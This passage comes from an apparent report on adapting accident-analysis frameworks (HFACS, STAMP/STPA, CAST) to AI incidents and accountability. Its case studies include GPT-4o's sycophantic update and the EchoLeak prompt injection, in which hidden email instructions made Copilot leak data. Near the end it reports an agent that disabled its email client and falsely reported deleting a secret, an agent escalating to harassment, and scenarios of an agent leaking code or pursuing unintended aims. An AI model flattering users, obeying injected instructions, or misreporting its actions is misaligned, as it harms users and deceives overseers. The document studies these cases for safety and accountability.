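Some of these categories matter less outside a cockpit, such as perceptual errors, which come mainly from visual illusions and disorientation. The supervisory categories transfer better and are the most useful for accountability. An investigator needs evidence that a supervisor knew about a problem before recording a failure to correct it, and has to identify the rule that was broken before recording a supervisory violation. When a violation is routine, Shappell and Wiegmann tell investigators to look higher up for the people who are not enforcing the rule.

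The categories can also protect front-line workers from blame. The overloaded clerk in the charger case would come under physical or mental limitation, and investigators would then ask who set the workload. But category names such as "unsafe supervision" often imply that somebody did badly, whereas an AcciMap box records only that a decision contributed to the failure.

### How investigators code an accident

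The US armed forces now use a much longer list. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) contains about a hundred codes, such as SP007, "Authorized Unnecessary Risk". In Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data*, the safety centres of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Coast Guard agree to use these codes so that their data are uniform. Assigning the codes takes four steps.

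1. Find all the causes. Investigators reconstruct the sequence of events and ask why each abnormal event happened, before they look at any codes.
2. Work out how the causes are related. A latent condition may have led to the unsafe act directly, acted through another condition, or only made the damage worse.
3. Choose the codes, using a set of questions for each level. At the lowest level, investigators decide whether the unsafe act was an error or a "known deviation", a deliberate breach of a rule whose bad outcome nobody intended.
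4. Write a statement of the evidence for each code. If this proves difficult, the code probably does not apply or the investigators need to go back to the evidence.

The department warns investigators not to stretch a code to cover something it doesn't describe. It also wants them to treat near misses as rigorously as serious accidents, because the same latent conditions are often present in both. Two further rules cause problems when the accident involves AI. Investigators must code at least one individual precondition, such as fatigue or overconfidence, for every unsafe act. And if a leader commits the active failure, investigators must code that leader as a separate "mishap person", with preconditions of their own.

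### Adding regulators and other outsiders

The original HFACS stops at the top of the organisation. That suited the US military, which handled its own maintenance and air traffic control, but it was too narrow for civil aviation. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) added five outside influences: maintenance, airports, air traffic control, regulation and other people. The ATSB's *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2010) places these beside the hierarchy because outsiders can affect any level directly. Across 2,025 Australian accidents, regulatory influence predicted both poor organisational processes and inadequate supervision. Accident records, like Rasmussen's four disasters, leave out the cases that ended safely, so this finding does not prove that regulators caused either problem.

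Other researchers have added a true fifth level. *Extending HFACS Beyond the Organizational Boundary* (Mendonca, 2026) describes versions for railways and mining with a level called "outside factors", and proposes a level for aviation that deals only with the state. Its five categories cover laws and institutions, the regulator's resources, certification, surveillance, and intervention when the regulator finds a problem. Mendonca tested it on the 2024 crash of VoePass Flight 2283 in Brazil, which killed all 62 people on board, and found state-level influences in surveillance, intervention and the lasting resolution of known deficiencies.

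HFACS probably needs both additions when it is applied to AI. When a deployer uses another company's model, the developer is an outside influence in the Australian sense, because it can affect the deployer's operating staff by changing the model, without going through their managers. A regulator that knows about a lab's weak safety process and does nothing about it belongs on Mendonca's fifth level.

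### A worked example: the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Within days, OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

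OpenAI trains these updates partly by rewarding the model for answers that score well on several signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it said that several changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

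OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good before the launch. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No launch test tracked sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the A/B results over the testers.

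By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Neither account describes harm to a particular user, so the episode may be a hazard rather than an incident under the OECD's definition.

The table codes these findings with version 8.0.

| What OpenAI reported | Closest code | Fit |
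|---|---|---|
| It added a reward signal based on users' ratings | PE205, Automated System Created a Hazardous Condition | Forced: the code is for a machine that leads a person into an unsafe act, and here people trained a machine to behave badly |
| Its tests looked good but could not detect sycophancy well | OR008, Failure to Provide Adequate Information Resources | Good: the definition includes tools for collecting and analysing safety data |
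| Some testers felt that something was off | SI006, Lack of Supervisory Responses to Critical Information | Partial: decision-makers considered the concern before setting it aside, and it was vague |
| It launched anyway | AE205, Ignored a Caution/Warning | Forced: the person must have understood the warning and put a greater immediate threat first |
| It launched anyway | SP007, Authorized Unnecessary Risk | Good, if a particular leader had the authority to accept the risk |
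| No launch test tracked sycophancy, a risk that staff had discussed | OP002, Organizational Program or Operation not Adequately Assessed | Good |
| The review process did not formally treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch | OP003, Provided Unclear, Impractical, or Inadequate Policy | Good |

The organisational codes fit best. An investigator who began with the launch decision and followed them upward would probably have recommended much the same changes as OpenAI then made or promised. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when other results looked good.

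The lower levels fit this case badly. If the mishap person is whoever approved the launch, the department's rule requires an individual precondition for that person, but OpenAI didn't describe anyone as tired, rushed or overconfident. The nearest code is PC110, "Inaccurate Expectation", because OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. But it gave that expectation as its reason for not announcing the update, not for launching it. A careful coder would leave the precondition blank, which breaks the rule.

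The codes also omit a connection that may be the most important in the case. The flattery may have improved the A/B results, because users can prefer agreeable answers. The fault would then have looked like success to the people deciding whether to go ahead, as with the charger agent's closure rate.

OpenAI's accounts cause a different problem because they use "we" for the people who trained, reviewed and approved the model. HFACS separates supervisors from the wider organisation, but nobody outside the company can tell from these accounts whether a product manager or the chief executive took the decision. The accounts also do not explain why the research on emotional reliance had not yet led to a launch test. Codes for inadequate staffing or funding might apply, but an outside coder could not write the supporting statement for them.

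### When the last act is the model's

Treating the launch as the unsafe act also avoids the question of what counts as the operator. Version 8.0 defines an active failure as the operator's last action or inaction before the accident. The last action before any harm was a flattering reply from the model, so an analyst who applied this definition strictly would have to classify GPT-4o as the operator.

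GPT-4o's sycophancy does not fit either of the HFACS categories of unsafe acts, errors and violations. An error is an act that fails to achieve its intended outcome, but training had rewarded the kind of flattering replies GPT-4o gave. A violation is a deliberate breach of a known rule. Sycophancy goes against the Model Spec, but OpenAI reported no evidence that the model was knowingly defying it. Most of the individual preconditions for unsafe acts, such as illness, fatigue and stress at home, do not apply to software.

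Some work on automation avoids the problem because a person is still in control. *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, combines HFACS with STPA, a method for finding hazards in how a system is controlled. HFACS can classify the unsafe acts of the operator who monitors and directs these ships from a remote centre, but an AI agent working alone has no such operator.

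### Sorting causes around the agent

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the agent instead. It cites HFACS as an example of how safety-critical industries trace causes, and proposes three types of cause for incidents involving AI agents.

System factors are fixed features of the agent that come from how people built it. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that connects the model to users and tools. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

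Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as how clearly the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it could access. They also include prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues sort them into four functions that an agent performs in order, and illustrate them with an agent adding payments to a web application. The agent might overlook existing code (observation) or fail to grasp that subscriptions require repeat billing (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error-handling code (action execution). They use "cognitive" only for flaws that an observer can see in the agent's output or behaviour, so they are not claiming that the agent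 has a human-like mind.

In their causal chain, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. They accept that system and contextual factors can overlap. For example, a badly chosen reward is part of the system, but it also expresses a goal that comes from the task. They advise using whichever category helps most in finding a remedy.

Ezell and colleagues test the scheme on EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The system factor was scaffolding that did not filter the malicious input or the harmful output. The contextual factor was the email in an inbox that Copilot could read. Ezell and colleagues could not determine the cognitive error from public information. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden command from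 a real request, or recognised the command as malicious and complied anyway.

They therefore specify the evidence an investigator needs:

- activity logs, including prompts, actions and the model's written reasoning
- system documentation, including a record of what changed in each version, and sometimes access to the model itself
- details of the tools, including what the agent tried to do with them and what errors came back

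A model's written reasoning can help identify all three types of cause, although it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Labs may also delete the evidence before anyone asks for it. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both it and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues want labs to keep complete logs for an initial period, and to keep them longer when an investigation or a risky use justifies it. They also note that public incident databases lack this material and that developers have little incentive to share it, but that governments can require them to.

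### What the new scheme gains and loses

Ezell and colleagues use the GPT-4o case as an example of a system factor, and their list includes feedback that sets an undesirable proxy goal, such as maximising human approval. That description fits the new reward signal far better than any military code does. An investigator using it would also know to ask for the record of training changes and the data on users' ratings.

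Ezell and colleagues describe human-factors methods as tracing causes from organisational practices down to individual errors, and say their own framework follows a similar chain. But it loses the levels for supervision and organisation. Its system factors include choices about training and design, which cover the reward signal, but it has no category for the testers' concerns, the missing sycophancy test or the decision to launch. An investigator might still learn that the test was missing, because Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep their evaluation methods and results.

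This omission is serious for accountability because much of the remedy lay at those levels. The second account lists six improvements to OpenAI's process, all of which concern testing, approval or communication. The first account also included promised changes to training and the use of feedback, so both kinds of cause were real. An investigator who used only the new scheme would find the people who chose the reward signal but could miss the people who approved the launch. Ezell and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and they set out to explain why agents misbehave, not to decide who should answer for it.

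"Cognitive error" is harder to assess. Ezell and colleagues define it broadly enough to include misaligned behaviour, such as an agent manipulating a user into buying a product when it should be finding one that meets the user's needs. Their list also includes selecting or prioritising the wrong goals, which could cover GPT-4o's flattery.

But most of the other entries describe an agent doing a task badly, by missing information, misreading it or planning poorly. Listing competent pursuit of the wrong aim with them can suggest the wrong remedy. Some models comply with harmful requests written in base-64, a simple text encoding, because they do not recognise them as harmful. Ezell and colleagues call this a failure of understanding, and a model that understood better might refuse. But a sycophantic model that understood its users better might just flatter them more effectively. The two possible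 explanations of EchoLeak also call for different remedies, since better comprehension would help only if Copilot had failed to recognise the command.

A practical fix is to use both schemes. Investigators can describe the agent with Ezell and colleagues' three types of factor, and also ask whether it failed at its task or succeeded at something nobody wanted. They can then use the top two levels of HFACS to cover the people who built, tested and approved the agent. They would need the lab's training records and logs for the agent, and the names, dates and reasons behind those people's decisions. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o include an outline of the training and several dates, but no names.

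## Control-structure models: accidents as lost control between levels

OpenAI's staff made several changes to GPT-4o that each looked beneficial, but the combined changes probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) for cases like this, in which each part works as designed but the combination does harm. STAMP builds on Rasmussen's hierarchy and treats an accident as a loss of control between levels.

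### Accidents in which no part fails

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several such accidents. During a planned test, a navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's way, so the software fired a live one instead. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. These were expected to give false signals as the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

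Engineers have traditionally analysed safety by dividing a system into parts, working out how each part might fail, and combining the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as together, and are not subject to feedback loops. Systems that depend on software often don't meet these conditions. Sorting failures by level has a similar weakness, because an investigator can check every level for errors and still miss a harmful interaction between two parts that each worked correctly.

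These examples may still involve mistakes. Somebody left the false signals out of the lander's requirements, and Leveson and Thomas blame flaws in the engineering process. An HFACS coder could record that as an organisational failure, and an AcciMap could include it too, since its boxes need not be failures. But neither method requires the analyst to check, for each pair of levels, what information one should have passed to the other.

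Leveson and Thomas also report that STPA, the hazard-analysis method based on STAMP, found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, in every comparison. Because they developed STPA and the older methods they name are engineering techniques such as fault trees, these results provide little evidence of how STAMP compares with AcciMap or HFACS.

### Controllers and what they believe

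A safety constraint is a limit that a system must stay within, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The controller that enforces it may be a person, team, regulator or computer program. Controllers act through control actions, such as rules, orders or commands to a machine, and receive feedback on the results. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of what it controls, and accidents often happen because this picture is wrong.

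The pedals of a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although pilots did not break the same pedals in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops. Without this feedback, pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The university could have punished the pilots or bought stronger pedals, but Leveson and Thomas conclude that the best solution was to fix the software.

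*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. Four are familiar from Rasmussen and Reason: accidents involve the whole system, operators' errors are a product of their environment, systems drift towards higher risk, and blame hinders learning. Two others are that reliable components can be unsafe and that reliable software can be too, because most serious software accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The last is that a low estimated probability of harm is a poor substitute for a constraint. Training a model to maximise a reward may make a dangerous output less likely, but it cannot rule one out.

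Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the system, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. He uses them to examine the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions, had no safeguards, and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe argues that a proper analysis would have led to better legal protection for people who disputed the verdict. Appeals would have given officials feedback and given families a forum in which officials had to justify themselves.

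### STPA: looking for lost control in advance

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) has four steps. The lab that trained the complaints agent in the charger case could have used it before release.

The analyst starts with the losses people want to prevent, such as a fire in a customer's kitchen, and the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if conditions are bad enough. In this case, the hazard is that the agent has closed a report of a dangerous product and nobody has read it. The safety constraint is the reverse of the hazard, so the agent must not close a report of danger until a person has read it.

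The second step is to draw the control structure, with the most powerful controller at the top.

| Controller | What it can order or do | What it needs to hear back |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Set labs' duties and the regulator's powers | How well the law is working |
| Regulator | Make rules, inspect labs and impose penalties | Incident reports and audit results |
| Lab leadership | Release or suspend the agent, and fund its testing | Test results, staff warnings and deployers' reports |
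| Research team | Change the reward signal and limit what the agent may do | Logs of the agent's actions, and whether customers' problems were solved |
| Agent | Close a complaint or pass it to a person | Whether the customer still has the problem |

The agent is in the first column because it controls what happens to complaints, even though the team controls the agent. The retailer would have its own structure alongside this one, with instructions and reports passing between the two.

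The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. Suppose the agent has begun closing reports of danger. Leadership must order the team to suspend it until the problem is fixed. To know that this is necessary, leadership has to hear how many such reports the agent is closing unread, which the team can estimate by having people read a sample. The closure rate will not reveal the problem, because the agent's shortcut raises it. Leadership also needs confirmation that the suspension has taken effect. The order to suspend can be unsafe in four ways:

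- Leadership never gives it.
- Leadership gives it when suspension is itself dangerous, for example because the retailer has nobody to read the complaints that the agent was handling.
- Leadership gives it at the wrong time, such as after weeks of argument about lost revenue.
- The suspension lasts for the wrong length of time, perhaps because leadership lifts it before anyone has tested the fix.

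In the last step, the analyst works out why each of these might happen, since different causes need different repairs. Leadership might fail to suspend the agent because nobody reads the sample, because the team reports only the closure rate, or because executives believe that closing a complaint means the problem is solved.

### CAST: reconstructing lost control afterwards

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies STAMP after an accident. The investigator identifies the hazard and the safety constraint that the system violated, then examines each component of the control structure. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list what to establish for each component: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the circumstances that explain those actions, and the flaws in its process model.

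The people who approved the GPT-4o update were presumably responsible for keeping harmful behaviour out of a release. Their unsafe control action was to approve the launch, which they did because the test results were good and no launch test checked for sycophancy. Their process model may have included the mistaken belief that if users approved of the model, it was good for them, although OpenAI's accounts do not quite say so.

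CAST suits this case better than the military version of HFACS, which required a personal precondition such as fatigue. An investigator using CAST asks why the decision made sense to the people who made it. If flattery improved the A/B results, the investigator would also record that the fault had distorted the feedback about itself.

### Seeing a missing duty

STAMP helps with accountability because the analyst has to write down what each controller is responsible for. If no controller enforces a constraint, a duty is missing. If a controller has a duty but no feedback, or no control action that would work, it can't carry out that duty, like the clerk with two thousand complaints a night. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the result as a traceable accountability chain, which connects a harm to the people who can mitigate it.

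The lack of a working forum is harder to see. An arrow from a lab to a regulator shows that the regulator receives reports, but not whether it can demand an explanation or punish a bad one. The responsibilities in the diagram can also mislead, since some may be only the analyst's opinion of what a person should have done. An investigator should note whether each one comes from a law, a contract, a company policy or the analyst.

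Leveson did not design STAMP to identify culprits. In the paper that introduced it, she wrote that the most effective accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved. Dobbe agrees that blame is harmful but argues that system safety has produced better ways to organise individual responsibility. He wants organisations to decide openly how to judge risky acts, who takes part in those judgements, and how people can appeal.

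### What analysts have found in AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tested STPA on three systems: a Dutch tool to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program to set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author drew three control diagrams for each system, based on published work and conversations with developers. For the image generators, she also interviewed eight people and held a workshop with fifteen.

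In all three cases, feedback was missing between teams responsible for different parts of development. For example, developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier, with no channel for telling that group about problems. In the image-generation case, a responsible-AI analyst set safety requirements for the data, and a product manager passed them to the data scientist. The data scientist gave the analyst no feedback, so the analyst could not easily tell whether the data met the requirements. An AcciMap might not show this gap if the gap had not yet caused an accident.

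Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found a different gap, between responsibility and authority. He studied how an AI agent used for research at an imagined lab might leak the company's code. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted leak but delays shutting the agent down. The company wants the research finished, and the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough. The team also has a duty to stop the leak but lacks the authority to overrule research leaders. Other scenarios involve a software bug, weak monitoring and mistaken assumptions about human reviewers.

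Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. His study demonstrates STPA but doesn't fairly compare it with other methods, because the published safety argument he started from was only a sketch. He also doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes. He cites better evidence of its practical value from a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

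Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, looked more closely at what happens when people misunderstand an AI system's aims, which was not the main focus of either earlier study. They took the simple case of people supervising a system that contains an AI while it is in use, and went through each part of the control loop to see how the AI could cause a loss of control.

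Some of the causes they list have little to do with how the AI behaves. Regulation may lag behind the technology, leaving supervisors without adequate constraints to enforce. An organisation may depend so heavily on a system that its staff are unwilling to switch it off. People may also relax safeguards after a period without accidents, even though they were only lucky.

Other causes involve false beliefs about the AI. Supervisors may think it is pursuing the aim they intended when training has given it a different one, and their tests may not distinguish the two. The AI's aim is part of what supervisors control, so their mistake about it is a flaw in their process model. This gives misalignment a clear place in the analysis, which HFACS did not offer for GPT-4o's flattery. An investigator can then ask what evidence the supervisors had for their belief and whose job it was to check it.

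Barrett and colleagues do not try to solve alignment, do not promise that their list is complete, and leave open whether the approach can handle far more capable AI. They tried the approach on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to apply. This test shows that the list is usable, at least by the people who wrote it, but not that it would predict real failures.

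Salmon, Baber and colleagues studied an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. They used two system-analysis methods instead of STAMP and found five categories of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. They judged that existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks, but that conventional safety management had never had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence. They called for new controls on developers, within the AI itself and across the wider system of people and institutions. A study of an imagined aircraft cannot establish how likely any of these risks is, but notably, specialists in conventional safety treated misaligned goals as a new kind of problem and not as another performance fault.

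### Who draws the boundary

An analysis using STAMP is valid only within the boundary the analyst draws. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 practitioners at six companies about STPA and an older failure-analysis method. Many liked the structure STPA would give their work, but some found it hard to see where a control diagram should end and wondered how the method would work for a large language model with many possible uses. These were first impressions, formed after about five minutes of introduction and ten of discussion, but the difficulty is real. One research scientist said that people who build machine-learning systems find it very hard to write down a model of the whole system.

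The researchers added their own objections that an analysis based on one setting may not hold in another, and that STPA cannot be used to judge whether a technology is good for society. For example, applying it might make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer without addressing whether anyone should automate that task.

Defenders of STPA can reply that a written boundary can at least be challenged. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal version of the last step, partly so that reviewers can check whether the scenarios are complete. This check helps to find gaps inside the boundary, but analysts have to redraw the boundary to find what lies outside it. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts crime. Its developers may remove bias from its outputs, but police may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily,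 and the developers may then retrain the software on those arrests. An analyst will miss this loop unless the analysis includes the police.

Barrett and colleagues add that drawing a control structure can reveal that nobody could control the proposed system, which is a reason not to build it. This partly addresses the complaint that STPA never questions the technology itself. The complaint still applies to the gender classifier, which people might have good reason to reject even if they can control it.

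The main danger for accountability is that whoever draws the boundary can leave themselves out. Dobbe warns that system-safety methods "will always redraw, solidify, and impose power relationships", and wants analysts to make this explicit. He advises system designers to include conditions they have some control over, and also to address the surrounding institutions. A lab that followed only the first part of this advice could carefully diagram its staff and software but omit the regulator. Mylius drew his boundary around the company, and Barrett and colleagues left the management and regulatory levels largely out of scope. Both choices were reasonable for a first demonstration, but an inquiry into a real accident would need a wider boundary, chosen by someone other than the lab.

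## The objection that causes do not show who must answer

The main objection to using layered models for accountability is that a causal map cannot supply grounds for deciding which contributors to an accident should answer for it. Widening the analysis brings in more contributors without settling that question. Stanton and colleagues' AcciMap of the Tempe crash includes 19 actors, and a court or regulator that wanted an explanation would still need other grounds for deciding which of them to call.

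### Investigations that avoid blame

Rasmussen and Svedung did not intend AcciMap for allocating responsibility, and Shappell and Wiegmann likewise designed HFACS to prevent accidents. Investigators also have a practical reason to avoid blame, because they depend on people to tell them what happened. An engineer who expects a prosecutor to read her interview has good reason to say little. Both Reason and *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) base good safety practice on a just culture.

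Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England tells patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause", because of its strong association with blame and liability. They think it is easy to overstate this worry, because causing harm is not enough to make someone liable or blameworthy. Their reasoning is sound, but it may not reassure a witness who has to guess what a prosecutor will do with her answers.

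Separating learning from blame works only if some other body addresses accountability. After the Tempe crash, this happened only for the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, as Ryan and colleagues report. Uber settled the family's civil case without admitting liability, so no court ruled on its liability. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity to test important questions about liability for AI.

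### When everyone contributed

The problem of many hands, which Bovens wanted forums to solve, goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Ryan and colleagues summarise his view that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for what a complex organisation does. Thompson's examples include the 2007 banking crisis and the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He noted that in such cases some people unfairly escape blame and others unfairly take it.

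An AcciMap can make this problem worse. Everyone responsible for a box on the diagram can truthfully say that many others contributed too.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that developers dismiss bugs as unavoidable, that people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and that software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. She and her co-authors revisit all four in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). Nissenbaum feared that nobody would take responsibility after a computer caused harm, either because people were puzzled about who was at fault or because they were avoiding the question. A causal map can help with the puzzlement but does little about the avoidance, since a company that knows exactly what it did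 can still decline to discuss it.

Cooper and colleagues add that the people who should answer for a harm need not have caused it directly. An institution may designate someone because of their seniority, their ability to explain what happened, or their ability to pay. The law does something similar when it makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence. An investigator who looked only at causes could miss these people.

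### The nearest human takes the blame

When many people contribute to a failure, blame often falls on whoever was closest to it, as it did on the safety driver at Tempe. Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for such people and stressed how little control they often have. Her two main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

In 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level in the control room, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe that helped start the accident, but chose not to shut down the reactor.

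Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but not yet on this aircraft.

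An AcciMap of either accident would include these wider causes. But official investigators had already described many of them, and journalists still concentrated on the operators. One news agency's story about the official report on Three Mile Island mentioned poor control room design only at the end. This is good evidence for the objection, because it suggests that publishing a fuller list of causes may not change who is blamed.

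Elish also shows how rules can create a crumple zone in advance. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Crumple zones do not always form. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and people blamed the manufacturer, not the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the company. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong, apart from patients' complaints of pain. Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised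 accident, and she notes that the operator's position also differed between the cases. Three accidents and their coverage, mostly in the American press, are enough to show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

An AI agent that works alone may have no operator nearby to blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge such cases. In five online experiments, British and American participants read fictional stories about hacked bank accounts and rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100.

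In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to hack accounts. On average, participants gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. When the user ordered the hacking, the average scores were 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. Participants judged humans more harshly than AI for the same choice. When an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack accounts, the human scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI in that position.

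A fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version the developer had skipped its security tests, and in another it had found the danger but released the system anyway. Participants rated the developer's causal role and blame about the same in both versions. An investigator would want to distinguish the two cases, because only the second developer knew of the danger. Adding the developer lowered ratings of the user but hardly affected ratings of the AI.

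The last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. With this description, when the user had only asked for money, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. An analyst drawing an AcciMap also has to decide whether to draw an AI system as one box or several. If readers react as these participants did, that decision will affect how much they blame everyone else.

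These results come from members of the public responding to short stories, rather than judges or regulators deciding real cases. But Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. The results also suggest that Nissenbaum's worry about blaming the computer was justified. Blaming an AI system leads to no explanation or penalty unless someone pursues the people behind it.

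### Nobody controls the whole supply chain

The people in Thompson's problem of many hands can all work for one organisation, whose chief executive can at least order an internal inquiry. Often nobody has that authority over everyone involved in an AI product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that typically no single actor controls the whole chain of companies that produce, deploy and use an AI system. For example, a university may buy exam-supervision software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition.

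The chain can also change from one use to the next. If one company's service detects a face in a video, it may send the image to a second company's service to identify the person, and the result may go to a third company's service that raises an alarm. Cobbe and colleagues observe that the full list of participants may become clear only after the outcome. Each participant also has an "accountability horizon", beyond which it cannot see who else is involved. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have still documented relatively little about which organisations supply which.

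Layered models such as Rasmussen's hierarchy assume that people at each level can direct those below them, but a deployer cannot direct the developer of its model. It can only rely on a contract, often the developer's standard one. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a customer may depend heavily on a large provider that depends little on any one customer. An AcciMap could hide this difference in power by placing both companies' managers on the same level.

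Sometimes an investigator cannot tell whose agent did the damage. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent instructed to stop customers from cancelling a service. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work and escalates to harassment. The recipient has the messages but may not know who deployed the agent or which company's model wrote them. The company that hosts the model has logs linked to its own customer's account, but no efficient way to find the conversation that produced the messages.

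Chocron and colleagues propose putting a distinctive marker, such as an unusual reference code, in something the agent will read. An authorised body would then ask the model's host to search a narrow period of its logs for the marker. They report near-perfect detection when the agent's owner is not trying to hide. For owners who rewrite incoming text, they suggest markers based on meaning, which are hard to remove without making the agent worse at its task. The method needs a cooperative host that keeps logs, and it does not cover people who run models on their own machines. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigation can solve individual cases, but they worry that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can trace them.

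Responsibility can be unclear even when everyone involved is known. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents with email accounts and their own virtual machines, on which they could run commands, misbehave. In one case, someone who did not own an agent asked it to delete a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client and reported success, although the secret was still recoverable. Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for fault: the person who asked, the agent, its owner, the developers of the agent software, and the provider of the model. They do not choose among the five, and conclude that responsibility in such systems can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced under current designs.

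### Known companies often do not answer

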